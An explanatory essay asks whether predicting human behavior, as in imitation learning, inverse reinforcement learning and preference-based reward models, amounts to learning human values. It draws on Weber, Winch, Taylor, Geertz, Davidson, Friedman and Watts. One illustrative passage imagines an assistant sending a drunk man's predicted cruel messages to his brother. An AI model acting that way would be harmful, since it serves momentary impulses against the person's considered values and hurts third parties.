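# Is statistical prediction of human behavior enough for learning human values?

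## What does it mean to learn values from behavior?

Value learning covers any method by which a machine infers what people value from data, instead of following a fixed rule written by programmers. The data are mostly records of behavior, such as what people write and which of two options they pick. Developers train a statistical model to predict this behavior, that is, to give high probability to what people did, and then use the model as a guide to what people care about. Long before anyone tried this with a machine, philosophers and social scientists were arguing over whether being able to predict human conduct means understanding it.

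A stock example in that argument is a wink, described by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and best known from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's retelling in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973). Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one in an involuntary twitch and the other to signal to a friend that a plot is on. A camera would record the same movement twice, but only the winker is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, using a code his society already has and keeping the rest of the company from knowing. Ryle then adds a third boy, who parodies the wink to amuse his friends and may practice the parody at home in front of a mirror. The original wink may even have been a fake, meant to make onlookers believe in a plot that did not exist, and the camera would still record the same movement in each case.

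*Behavior* is whatever an observer could record, such as the closing eyelid, a purchase or a sentence. The *meaning* of an action is what it counts as for the people involved, such as a signal or mockery. A *reason* is a consideration that a person acts on, such as "he needs to know the teacher is coming". A *value* is what a person cares about and would stand by on reflection, as distinct from whatever moves them at the moment. The winker's value might be loyalty to his friend or a love of mischief, and the wink would look the same in either case.

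This example shows only that a twitch and a wink look the same on a film of the eyelids. Someone who believes in prediction can answer that if the film also shows the friend's face, the teacher at the door and the next ten minutes, a good statistical model will sort twitches from winks about as well as the other boys in the room do, since they cannot see inside anyone's head either. The usual retort is that the other boys know the code, which the model does not, and that they did not learn it by counting eyelid movements. Much of the dispute is about whether a model could learn such a code from records of its use.

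*Brief Note on the Origins, Evolution, and Meaning of the Qualitative Research* (Ponterotto, 2006) quotes another of Ryle's cases, in which a lone golfer hits six balls, one after another, toward the same green, collects them, walks back and does it again. An observer who had never heard of golf could soon predict the next stroke very well, but he would go wrong on the day of a match, when the golfer plays a single ball and walks on after it. An observer who understood that the golfer had been practicing for a match would expect this change.

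### What the machine predicts

The simplest way to learn from people is imitation. Developers record the situations a person was in and what the person did in each, then train a model to estimate $P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation})$, the probability of each possible action given the situation. The result is a policy, a rule for what an agent does in every situation. The policy need not represent what the person wanted. If the driver who supplied the data tends to brake late, the model will brake late too.

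Inverse reinforcement learning tries to get behind the conduct. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a formal stand-in for values that gives each situation and action a number, and searches for conduct that earns a high total. The inverse method starts from the conduct and asks which reward function would make it a sensible thing to do. To answer, it needs some assumption about the planner, the process (with all its biases) that turns a person's rewards into actions. A common choice is that people pick better actions more often, but not always:

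$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. At $\beta = 0$ the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfection. The program looks for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable. This function is meant to represent what the person wants, but the program still judges it by how well it predicts actions. The late-braking driver may care little for comfort, or may care a lot and misjudge distances. The method's answer depends on the planner it assumes, and there is a proof that behavior alone cannot determine which explanation is right.

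A reward model learns from comparisons. In the usual arrangement, which Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, describe, a language model writes two responses to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the picks. The standard link between the two is the Bradley–Terry formula:

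$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This model predicts which response a rater will choose. If two responses have equal scores, it predicts that raters will split evenly. If response A leads by one point, it predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by three points, about 95%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then adjust the language model until its responses score highly. Direct preference optimization, a later method, drops the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, so it still depends on the same kind of data.

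A click records which answer a rater preferred, but not why. One rater may prefer an answer because it is accurate and another because it is flattering, and both leave the same record. Smart and colleagues found that many research teams have another language model make the comparisons instead of a person. A reward model trained on those comparisons predicts the language model's estimate of what a human would have picked.

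Before any of this, a chatbot's model is trained to predict the next word. It reads enormous amounts of text and learns to estimate $P(\text{next word} \mid \text{text so far})$ (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The behavior it learns from is writing, which differs from the other cases because people constantly write about why they did things. The data therefore contains their reasons, or at least their stated reasons. A model that learns how people talk about their reasons might learn the reasons themselves, or it might learn only how people talk about them.

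### Naturalism and interpretivism

Naturalism is the view that the general methods used to explain the rest of nature can also explain human action. According to *The Philosophy of Social Science* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its supporters want theories that observation can test and causal explanations based on lawlike regularities, and most want scientists to keep their own moral judgments out of their work. On their classic account, explaining an event means showing that it follows logically from laws and the conditions at the time. The same argument made before the event is a prediction, which is why explanation and prediction have seemed so close. Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century founder of positivism, held that prediction is the aim of scientific explanation. But social science has found few laws. Even the law of demand, that people buy less of a thing when its price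 goes up, fails when buyers take a high price as a sign of quality, and it doesn't specify how much less they will buy. A large statistical model fits oddly into this program because it can forecast behavior without stating a law.

Interpretivism is the view that social science must grasp the meanings and reasons of the people it studies, and that causal regularities alone do not supply these. The encyclopedia's example is a man who raises his hand at a school board meeting. He may be voting, asking a question or pointing at the ceiling, and a full account of his arm muscles would leave that open. An anthropologist who studies a ceremony should, on this view, work out what it is for and what it means to the people who hold it. The ability to predict the next ceremony may come as a byproduct, but it is not the test of success. Max Weber, Peter Winch, Charles Taylor and Geertz all defended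 versions of the position, on rather different grounds. (The same word names two unrelated views, one about how institutional practice changes legal rights, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Legal Interpretivism*, associates with Ronald Dworkin, and one in the philosophy of mind about what fixes the content of a person's thoughts.)

### Enough for what?

Whether prediction is enough depends on what it is for. It could be enough to *forecast* what people do, which is the easiest claim to check, because researchers can hold back some records and measure how much probability the model assigns to what happened. It could be enough to *identify why* people do what they do, so that the system gets the reason for a movement right as well as the movement, and can tell a wink from a parody of a wink. Or it could be enough to *act well on people's behalf*, which means doing things for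 them that they would endorse on reflection.

A system can accurately predict what a person will do and still act badly on his behalf. Suppose a man sends cruel messages to his brother after a few drinks and apologizes the next morning. An assistant that has learned from his phone can predict the messages almost word for word and the hour he will send them. One evening he asks it to handle his correspondence, and it sends his brother what he would have sent. The prediction is correct, but the man is horrified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar conflict, in which a person wants to hurt someone but also regards the wish as shameful and contrary to values he holds more deeply.

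The apologies are behavior too, and the assistant predicts them just as well as the insults. But a training objective that rewards prediction treats both as events with a time and a probability, so something else has to determine that the man's morning apologies reflect his values and his midnight insults do not. Most people would say so without hesitation, and they would probably be right, but they would be relying on a view about drink, anger and regret that they did not get from the records.

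Knowing why someone acts does not guarantee good treatment either. A betting company may understand why a customer comes back after a heavy loss and use that to bring him back sooner. An assistant can also treat someone well without knowing his reasons. A crude rule such as "hold all messages to family until morning" would serve the man in the example quite well, even if the assistant had no theory of why he drinks. Still, understanding people's reasons probably helps a system act well across many situations.

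Predicting what a person would do also doesn't establish what a machine should do for them. Chen and Xie (2026) observe in *The Alignment Target Problem* that much alignment research uses how humans would act in a situation as the benchmark for a machine. But earlier experiments had shown that people do not always judge humans and AI systems alike. A machine could therefore do exactly what a person would have done and still act in a way that people think a machine should not.

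### What alignment researchers mean by "human values"

Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, and found no definition or description of values in 79% of them. 82% used preferences to represent values, and 9% used principles, meaning ideals or standards that people hold. Smart and colleagues trace the use of preferences to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can infer a person's goals from their choices. About 87% of the papers also used utility maximization, the idea that there is one quantity to make as large as possible.

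The team's sampling method probably pushes the preference figure up. They began with four well-known papers that helped establish training on human preferences, then took the most cited papers that cite those four. A search that started from moral philosophy or robotics would likely have found fewer papers about preferences. Some of the figures are also more reliable than others. Pairs of annotators agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper was about preferences or principles and 75% of the time on whether it defined values. They agreed only 53% of the time on whether its notion of value was "thin" (purely instrumental and calculating) or "thick" (descriptive and set in a social context), so the finding that only 3% of papers were thick should not count for much.

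*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the preference-based approach and holds that it dominates both theory and practice in the field, often under the names "reward" or "utility". A research brief from IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, says that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that a system that matches people's preferences will also match their values. However, in one of the four papers that Smart and colleagues started from, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) wrote that the method they developed fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

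McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, which they found through a database search up to November 2023 and by following up references. They looked for papers that at least tried to define value alignment, but still found "values", "goals" and "preferences" used interchangeably. To distinguish the three, they propose that values are the most general and abstract, goals are what values become in a particular context, and preferences are priorities among the available options and outcomes. They warn that inspecting a goal will not necessarily reveal which values led to it. A preference for one chatbot answer over another is even further from values, and most of the training data are at the level of preferences.

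## Why do some social scientists hold that human action must be interpreted?

Interpretivists disagree about what interpretation is needed for. Max Weber, in *Definition of Sociology*, used it mainly to explain why people do what they do. Peter Winch and Charles Taylor later argued that an observer needs it even to say what people did. The difference matters for a machine that learns from records, because most records already contain words such as "purchase" or "vote", and whoever chose those words had to interpret what people were doing.

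### Meaning and frequency

Weber, a German sociologist who died in 1920, wanted sociology to interpret social action in order to explain its causes. He defined "action" as any behavior to which a person attaches a meaning, and called grasping that meaning *Verstehen*, German for "understanding". He gave the example of a man chopping wood. A passer-by sees at once what the man is doing, which already takes some understanding, but has to find the motive to know why he is doing it. The man may be earning a wage, stocking up on firewood, enjoying the exercise or working off a fit of rage. Imagining oneself in his place helps but isn't essential, since "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar."

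On this view, a good account of an action should pass two tests. It is adequate at the level of meaning if the parts of the conduct fit together in a way that makes sense by ordinary habits of thought and feeling. It is causally adequate if experience shows that people will probably act this way. Weber's example is a problem in arithmetic. The correct solution makes sense by the rules of calculation, while a causal account would give the probability that people get the answer right or wrong, including by making typical errors. Suppose a teacher sets 17 × 6 to a hundred pupils, and 90 of them write 102 while seven write 62. If these frequencies hold from year to year, the teacher can use them to forecast the next class's answers well, but the answer 62 makes no sense until the teacher notices that those seven pupils forgot to carry the four.

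Weber thought that even a precise probability of an action remains incomprehensible if we don't know what the action means. He was just as firm that an interpretation without evidence is only a "peculiarly plausible hypothesis", because people may hide their real motives from themselves and similar acts may come from opposite motives. When motives conflict, often only the outcome shows which was stronger. Gresham's Law, the rule that bad money drives out good, meets both requirements. If two coins buy the same amount but one contains more silver, it makes sense to spend the poorer coin and keep the better one, and statistics confirm that the better coins disappear from circulation.

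Weber also had a method for analyzing conduct that is not rational. To analyze a panic on the stock exchange, the sociologist first works out what investors would have done without the panic, then uses fear to explain the difference. Weber warned that he used this method for convenience and that it did not show that people are mostly rational. Inverse reinforcement learning does something similar when it combines a reward function with a planner that makes mistakes.

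A naturalist can reply that the causal test is enough. If a regularity is reliable, people can use it to forecast and to intervene, whether or not anybody finds it comprehensible. Weber partly concedes this when he says that regularities without meaning, such as the effects of fatigue, are no less important but fall outside sociology as he defines it. That makes the test of meaning look like just a way to divide academic disciplines. But the teacher who knows that the pupils forgot to carry the four in 17 × 6 can also predict that they will write 76 for 18 × 7, which the frequencies of answers to 17 × 6 don't reveal. A naturalist can accept this as a reason to care about meaning, but will add that the explanation is valuable because it predicts something.

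### Does a feeling of understanding prove anything?

The American sociologist Theodore Abel (1948), in *The Operation Called Verstehen*, described how he came to understand a neighbor's behavior. When the weather turned cold, Abel saw the neighbor get up from his desk, chop some wood, carry it indoors and light a fire. He concluded that the neighbor felt chilly and wanted to get warm. He had imagined how a drop in temperature affects a person and what a fire provides, and connected the two with a maxim from his own experience, that people who feel cold look for warmth. He already knew the maxim, so the exercise taught him nothing new about people. It also showed only that his explanation was possible, since the neighbor might have lit the fire because he was expecting a guest. Abel accepted that such understanding is a good source of hunches, but held that only experiments and statistics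 can show how probable a hunch is.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, also argue that empathy is not enough to predict behavior. They use an example from the philosopher Edgar Zilsel. After enemy aircraft have bombed a town for a long time, an observer can easily understand by empathy why its people's morale would collapse, or why they would become defiant, so the observer cannot use empathy to predict which will happen. Hempel and Oppenheim add that empathy is not necessary either, because a scientist may be able to use general principles to explain and predict the behavior of psychotic patients, or of people in a very different culture, without empathizing with them.

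Hempel and Oppenheim accepted that motives could have a place in scientific explanation. When a speculator sells his cotton because he fears that he holds too much, his wish to avoid a loss and his belief that selling will prevent it both exist before the sale, so they can count among its causes like any other earlier condition. Motives, like electric charges, cannot be seen but can be tested for indirectly. Hempel and Oppenheim mention what the person says, and even slips of the tongue, as evidence of motives. They objected to the habit of attributing a motive after the event with no means of testing it.

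This seems right as an objection to treating empathy as proof, and Weber had said much the same. Hempel also demanded that every sound explanation rest on general laws, which is harder to defend because social science has found so few of them. According to *Hempel after 70 years* (2012), many social scientists now look instead for causal mechanisms that recur in different combinations. The sociologists Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly, for instance, used such mechanisms to explain how Black residents of Montgomery came to risk their lives for civil rights. But the point about the bombed town still holds without general laws, because a proposed mechanism also needs better support than a sense that it fits.

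The philosopher Schutz (1954), in *Concept and Theory Formation in the Social Sciences*, thought that such critics misunderstood *Verstehen*. In his view, it is the ordinary way people make sense of one another, not a private feeling in the scientist. People learn it from others and can check their understanding with others, as jurors do when they decide whether a killing was premeditated. Abel's own story supports this view. Abel may have been guessing about the chill, but he had already understood that his neighbor was chopping wood and lighting a fire, and he treated these as plain facts.

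### What counts as doing the same thing?

The British philosopher Peter Winch argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that to count events or find a regularity among them, an investigator must decide which of them are of the same kind. Physicists make that decision themselves in physics, but in social life the people under study have already made it, by rules of their own. Winch uses a parable from the Gospel of Luke in which a Pharisee thanks God that he is better than other people and a tax collector begs for mercy. Whether both men are praying depends on what prayer is, a religious question that describing their posture or voices can't answer. Very different movements can also count as the same kind of action, as when a handshake, a signature or a nod seals a deal.

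Winch took his idea of a rule from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Unlike a falling stone, a person following a rule can make a mistake. But any short run of behavior fits many rules. A pupil who writes 62 for 17 × 6 may have multiplied badly, or may have correctly followed an odd procedure of his own. According to Winch, it makes sense to speak of a mistake only where other people could in principle discover the rule and correct the person who breaks it. So to know what someone is doing, an observer has to learn the standards by which the people around that person would call it right or wrong.

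Winch concluded from this, against Weber, that statistics are not the final test of a doubtful interpretation of a custom, and that the investigator needs a better interpretation. He argued by analogy that understanding Chinese is different from knowing how probable the various Chinese words are, and that someone could have those statistics without realizing that they came from a language. This example was hard to challenge in 1958, because no statistical model could yet hold a conversation.

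Naturalists can best reply to Winch by accepting his point about classification but denying that explanation ends there. Once an investigator knows what counts as prayer in some community, why people there pray more in wartime is an ordinary causal question. An observer can also find evidence of the rules by recording how people react when someone breaks one, such as by laughing, frowning or showing him how to do it. Winch could answer that the observer must first recognize a frown as a reproach. Children start with only faces and sounds and still learn to do this, but they also take part and get corrected themselves, so their success does not prove that watching would be enough.

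Winch also held that explanations by reasons are not causal explanations. Many others who think human action must be interpreted disagree. Bevir and Blakely (2017) reject naturalism in *Why Political Science Is an Ethical Issue*, but they follow the philosopher Donald Davidson in treating reasons as a special kind of cause. They argue that earlier conditions never suffice to produce a human decision, because people can always think again. For example, an official deciding whether to launch a missile that will harm civilians may do something no one expected. This tells against exceptionless laws, but a statistical model doesn't need such laws, since it can correctly give a refusal a probability of 4%.

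### Practices that consist partly of meanings

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor criticized political scientists of his day who wanted to build on "brute data", meaning data that no one can dispute by offering another interpretation. The fact that someone put a marked slip of paper in a box seems to meet this standard, but calling the slip a vote requires interpretation, since the same act could be part of a raffle. The slips are votes only if the people involved distinguish a free choice from a forced one and treat the result as a decision that binds them all.

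Taylor's other example contrasts modern negotiation with decision-making in the traditional Japanese village, where decisions had to be unanimous. Modern bargaining takes place between separate parties, each with its own interests, who may walk out if the terms are bad. The villagers also talked until they agreed, but they did not see themselves as separate parties in this sense, so it would be a mistake to describe one of them as "breaking off negotiations". A researcher who coded both kinds of meeting as negotiation would be attributing to the villagers a practice they did not have.

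Political scientists' answer was to record behavior and then survey people about their beliefs and attitudes. Taylor thought this missed the kind of meaning he had in mind. A union and an employer may disagree about everything on the questionnaire and still share the practice of bargaining, with its notions of an offer, a concession and good faith. These "intersubjective meanings", as he called them, are part of the practice rather than people's opinions, so adding up individual answers will not produce them.

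Meaning can also change how a person reacts to the same event. In an example from the Mises Institute's *Conception and Understanding*, a man about to be cut with a knife will behave quite differently depending on how he interprets the cut. He may hold still for a surgeon but fight off an attacker.

One of the naturalists' two good replies to Taylor is that science has never needed brute data. Physicists use theory to interpret their instrument readings, and it is enough that competent observers agree. Similarly, election officials count ballots, and even hostile parties usually accept the totals. But the officials agree because they all know what a vote is. So Taylor seems right that the data contain interpretation, but wrong if he thought this must make them unreliable.

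The other reply is that science can sometimes do without people's own concepts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some naturalists want a neutral vocabulary for things found in nearly every society, such as birth, violence and hierarchy, and a short list of goals that all humans share, such as food, safety and status. They argue that a scientist who wants to explain revolutions in general, not only the Russian or Iranian one, has to leave out much local meaning. Taylor answers that social science cannot bypass people's understanding of themselves. The naturalists may well be right about explaining revolutions, but their list of goals is much too short for learning what a particular person values. A man who gives up a promotion to look after his father loses status, and we cannot tell from the list whether he acted out of devotion or guilt.

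Taylor thought people can be wrong about themselves. In his tradition, understanding someone is more like a conversation, in which either side may find that it was wrong. For example, a person may have a desire that conflicts with what he cares about most, and a friend may notice the conflict first. Taking people's word for what they value would therefore also fail to interpret them.

### Thick description, and turning it into numbers

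Geertz took the term "thick description" from Ryle. A thin description of the boy in front of the mirror is that his eyelid is contracting, and a thick one is that he is practicing a parody of a friend's wink. Geertz's own example comes from his field notes. In Morocco in 1912, Berber raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Under a local trade pact, Cohen was owed compensation several times the value of the stolen goods. He and the tribesmen who were his partners in the pact seized the flock of the robbers' tribe, and after some bargaining he came away with 500 sheep. When he arrived with them, the French, who had just occupied the area, didn't believe his story. They took him for a spy, imprisoned him and kept the sheep.

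A record of who moved which sheep, and where, would have been consistent with a debt, a theft or a reward for treason. To say what happened, Geertz had to describe how the trader, the Berbers and the French each saw it, and how they misread one another. He held that an anthropologist's data are already the anthropologist's interpretations of other people's interpretations. He also admitted that such interpretations are hard to assess. This is a serious weakness, because a skilled writer can make a wrong interpretation very convincing.

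The naturalist reply is to code the meanings, measure them and use them as variables. A research team writes down categories for disputes over livestock, say "compensation", "theft" and "tribute". Two coders read the same cases without consulting each other, and the team checks how often they agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa (named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, not the trader):

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

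Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.70, which most researchers would accept. The team can then test whether disputes end more peacefully when both sides see the payment as compensation.

Many interpretivists do not object to this. Bevir and Blakely complain that political scientists have mistaken a philosophical dispute for a choice between statistics and interviews. On their view, interpretivists may use regressions and mass polling whenever they help, as long as they pay attention to what the numbers mean to the people concerned. If that is right, much of the old dispute disappears. But agreement between coders still shows only that they share a reading. Two French officers would probably have agreed perfectly that Cohen was a spy.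 Even when kappa is high, a reading must still be checked against the people in the story.

### People who read about themselves

In *New Rules of Sociological Method*, the British sociologist Anthony Giddens (1976) described a further difference from natural science, which he called the double hermeneutic (hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation). Social scientists interpret a world that people have already interpreted, and those people, unlike the rocks a geologist studies, then take up the scientists' descriptions and act on them. For example, couples considering marriage have heard about the divorce rate, and Giddens noted in a later book that this knowledge may affect whether they marry and what they arrange about property. Later divorce figures will then partly reflect how people responded to earlier ones.

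Taylor had made a related argument against prediction. When people come to describe themselves in new terms, a forecaster can no longer adequately describe what they will do in the old terms, and one who already had the new terms would have made the change himself. "Burnout" is a modest example. After psychologists began to write about it in the 1970s, employees could resign because of it and employers could offer leave for it, though no earlier survey had included it as an answer.

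The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon (1954), in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, gave what is still the neatest naturalist reply. Suppose that some voters desert a candidate whom the polls show far ahead, so that if a pollster publishes a forecast $p$, the candidate's actual share will be

$$f(p) = 0.72 - 0.2p$$

If the pollster publishes 70%, the candidate gets 58%, and if he publishes 50%, the candidate gets 62%. But if he publishes 60%, the candidate gets 60%, so the forecast is correct. Simon proved that at least one forecast will come true as long as the result changes with the forecast without sudden jumps. A public prediction can therefore be correct even when people react to it.

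However, the proof assumes that the pollster knows $f$ and that voters move along a scale he already has, so it does not cover people who start to describe themselves in ways that nobody has thought of. An accurate forecast may also mislead someone who wants to learn what people value. The forecast of 60% was perfectly accurate partly because it changed the vote, and the candidate might have won 65% without a published forecast.

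### What a machine would have to see

If Weber is right, a learner that sees only behavior, meaning movements, places and times without words, has a difficult but not hopeless task. It could pass his causal test, and it would sometimes infer the motive from the surroundings, for instance if the woodcutter queues for his pay every Friday. It would do worse if he chopped out of rage, or if two motives led to the same chopping. Access to language would help a great deal, because people often say why they are doing something. But Weber thought that even honest people can be wrong about their motives, so their explanations are further evidence but don't settle the question.

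Abel's and Hempel's objections do not rule out either kind of learner. On their account, a machine needs hypotheses about motives that it can test, not empathy, and Hempel and Oppenheim explicitly allow what people say as part of the test. But the objections set a standard that a fluent machine could easily fail. A system that can produce a convincing motive for any act, once it knows what the person did, is in the same position as the observer of the bombed town. It should have to commit to a hypothesis before the outcome is known.

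If Winch is right, a learner without words is likely to group the wrong events together, and to treat a nod that seals a deal like any other nod. Few real systems learn without words. A program trained on a shop's records receives categories such as "refund" and "gift card" ready-made, so part of its success is due to the people who set them up. A system could also learn such categories from language, because people constantly use it to tell each other what counts as what, as in "that wasn't a promise, I was joking". Winch's remark about Chinese suggests that he would not have expected word statistics to be enough. But the remark is more an example than an argument, and it does not rule out that a system trained on such statistics might learn more than the statistics.

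Taylor's argument counts most strongly against relying on behavior alone. If voting and bargaining consist partly of shared meanings, then no amount of data without those meanings can describe a vote. But his argument is also the most favorable to learning from language, because he places these meanings in public practices and their vocabulary, where a reader can find them, rather than in private experience. He would still deny that there is one final reading for a machine to learn. And if understanding is like a conversation, a fixed body of text lacks something, because the people who wrote it cannot object to a reader's interpretation.

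Geertz's story shows that it also matters whose descriptions the machine learns from. A system that had read only the French garrison's reports would have learned to describe Cohen as a spy, and it would have predicted the next report very well. Giddens's point applies to both kinds of learner. A record of what people did or said in one decade reflects how they described themselves then, and if people read what the machine writes about them, some will change in response. New data would let the machine keep up with the change, but would not settle whether the earlier or later description of those people was better.

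## Does predicting what people do show that we know why they do it?

In the early 1960s many philosophers agreed with Winch that a person's reasons could not be causes of anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Donald Davidson did most to end that consensus, with his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001). Suppose a man exercises, wants to lose weight and believes that exercise will help. All of this can be true even if he goes to the gym only to see his friends. Davidson argued that the man exercises *because* he wants to lose weight only if this desire and belief cause him to exercise.

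### Two motives for one act

Davidson used "reason" to mean an attitude in favor of some kind of action, together with a belief that a particular action is of that kind. A reason explains what someone did only under some descriptions. Suppose a man comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light and, without his knowing it, warns a burglar that he is in. Turning on the light and warning the burglar are the same action described in two ways, but his wish for light is his reason only for turning on the light.

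Philosophers who followed Wittgenstein thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. A driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and that drivers signal by raising an arm, and he raises his arm. His action fits the pattern, but he may have been waving to someone on the sidewalk. Davidson accepted that a reason gives an action its place in a pattern, but the pattern shows only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, not that he acted on it. This does not quite prove that the link between the reason and the action is causal. Davidson argued that it is causal on the grounds that nobody had offered another good account of what it means to act because of a reason.

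If Davidson was right that reasons are causes, a science could look for them, and naturalists need no special kind of explanation for them. But he thought that no one could refine a rule such as "people give in to threats" into one that predicts reliably. The consideration that looks afterwards like *the* reason was one of several at the time, and a forecaster would have to know how the person weighed them. A causal claim does not need a reliable predictive rule, though. Anyone who sees a rock break a window knows why it broke, without knowing which blows break which windows. Davidson held that some law must cover each case, but it might be a law about neurons rather than reasons.

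He left open which data would pick out the right cause. In one of his examples, a person has two motives for poisoning Charles: to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. We could predict the poisoning from either motive, and the poisoner may sincerely name the kinder one and be wrong. An investigator could ask whether the poisoner would have done it if Charles had been healthy, and an attempt before Charles fell ill would be evidence against mercy. But if each motive was strong enough alone, the poisoner would have killed Charles even if one of them had been absent, and we still would not know which one he acted on.

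Davidson later described a harder case, in which a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and this wish so unnerves him that he loosens his hold. The wish caused the fall, but he did not drop the man for that reason. So even a machine that correctly found the mental cause of a movement might not have found a reason.

### Friedman's billiard player

Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that economists don't need to know why people act as they do. He held that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. Leaves grow around a tree roughly as if each one knew optics and moved to wherever it would get the most sun. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he were working out the angles from formulas. In the same way, Friedman thought, firms behave as if their managers calculated how to earn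 the highest return, partly because firms that stray too far from this go out of business. He did not believe that managers do the calculation, and he did not count it against the theory when they told researchers that they set prices in some other way. He thought that asking them was about as good a test as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long.

However, a theory can predict well even if its explanation is false, and then fail when conditions change. Whether a billiard player uses formulas or plays by feel, we would predict the same shots on his usual table. But if the owner of the billiard hall fits a slower cloth, a player who uses formulas could correct for it before his first shot, while one who plays by feel would leave a few balls short. Friedman can reply that the shots on the new cloth are just another test of prediction, which his hypothesis has failed.

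Friedman's reply is fair, and he cared about more than accuracy. He preferred the ordinary botanical explanation of leaves to the one he invented because it belongs to a theory that covers much more. This counts against an objection in a Mises Wire article that he could fault the old theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, only for inaccurate predictions. But his reply works only if somebody changes the cloth. Until then, successful predictions do not favor the true account over the false one, and Friedman himself wrote that if one hypothesis fits the evidence, infinitely many do.

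He also conceded that a hypothesis may work for one purpose and fail for another. His example is a system in which competing firms all charge for delivery as if they shipped from the same place. The assumption that firms pursue profit by any means may correctly predict when they will adopt this system, but it may not predict whether a prosecutor can find evidence of a conspiracy. Someone who wants to learn what people value is more like the prosecutor than like an economist forecasting prices, because they also need to know what people were trying to do.

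### Explanations that make sense

Sixty years later, sociologists had a similar argument. Duncan Watts (2014), in *Common sense and sociological explanations*, accused his colleagues of mistaking explanations that make sense for explanations that are true. When researchers find that schoolteachers changed their pupils' answers on standardized tests, they imagine themselves as teachers with low pay, a reward for high scores and little chance of getting caught, until the cheating seems natural. Watts complained that they then treat this feeling as evidence of the cause.

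Abel had said much the same about his neighbor's fire. Watts added that the habit serves people well in daily life because they mostly predict the behavior of those they know, in familiar situations, and soon find out if they are wrong. It serves sociologists badly because they explain strangers, crowds and past events, and rarely learn when they are wrong.

We also leave things out when we imagine why people act as they do. In one experiment that Watts cites, customers in wine shops bought more German wine when German music was playing, a detail that few people would include if they imagined choosing a bottle. The difficulty is worse with crowds, as a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows. In the model, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. Suppose that a hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second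 follows, and soon all hundred are rioting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would riot alone. A reporter would describe one crowd as furious and the other as calm, although they differ only in one person's threshold.

Watts counts Davidson among those at fault, for supposedly holding that people's stated reasons for their actions are self-evidently the causes. This is unfair, because Davidson himself used the poisoner as an example of someone who may be mistaken about why he acted.

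Watts's remedy is close to Friedman's. Researchers should build an explanation from some cases, then test it by predicting a case they did not use. The prediction may concern the past, and it may be a probability or a general pattern. Watts does not think passing this test is enough. The type of school people attended may predict their income well even if the schools make no difference, because different families choose different schools. Following the philosopher James Woodward, he says a causal explanation must also show what would have happened if the supposed cause had been different. Experiments are the most direct way to find out.

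Catherine Turco and Ezra Zuckerman (2017) replied in *Verstehen for Sociology* that Watts had shown only that *Verstehen* is not sufficient for a valid explanation, and that it might still lead to better predictions. Their best evidence concerns an experiment in which psychologists divide strangers into groups on a trivial basis, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The strangers then favor members of their own group, which had long looked like an automatic bias.

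Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues instead considered how the situation looks to a participant. Almost all that everyone knows about everyone else is which group they are in, so he can reasonably guess that people will cooperate within groups, and he has reason to worry about his reputation in his own. If that is why he favors his group, he should stop when people know their own groups but membership is not common knowledge. The researchers tested this, and the favoritism disappeared.

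Turco and Zuckerman also criticized an experiment by Watts and his colleagues, in which anonymous visitors to a website sampled unknown songs. When visitors could see how often others had downloaded each song, the hits became bigger and harder to predict. But outside the laboratory, fashions also fade, partly because people avoid liking what everyone else likes. Anonymous listeners have nobody to distinguish themselves from, so the experiment could not produce this effect.

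Watts replied that he had never objected to using *Verstehen* to think of explanations, only to using it to judge them. He imagined his colleagues at Microsoft Research training a model on every band in history. The model might account for 30% to 40% of the variation in success and show that having a single star helps, which would not help explain the Beatles. A cultural historian would mention the Liverpool skiffle scene, the baby boomers and a country grieving for President Kennedy, and readers would feel that they understood. But nobody can observe what would have happened to the Beatles if Kennedy had lived, so people can only imagine it, using the same faculty that produced the historian's story.

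Watts also pointed out that his critics had relied on intuition where it fails. They had written that anyone who imagines being in the situation can see that following a fashion becomes less attractive as more people do it, while joining a public project does not. Watts cited mathematical work showing that either pattern can occur in both settings, depending on the details. For example, people may well stay home from a park clean-up once they hear that fifty others are going.

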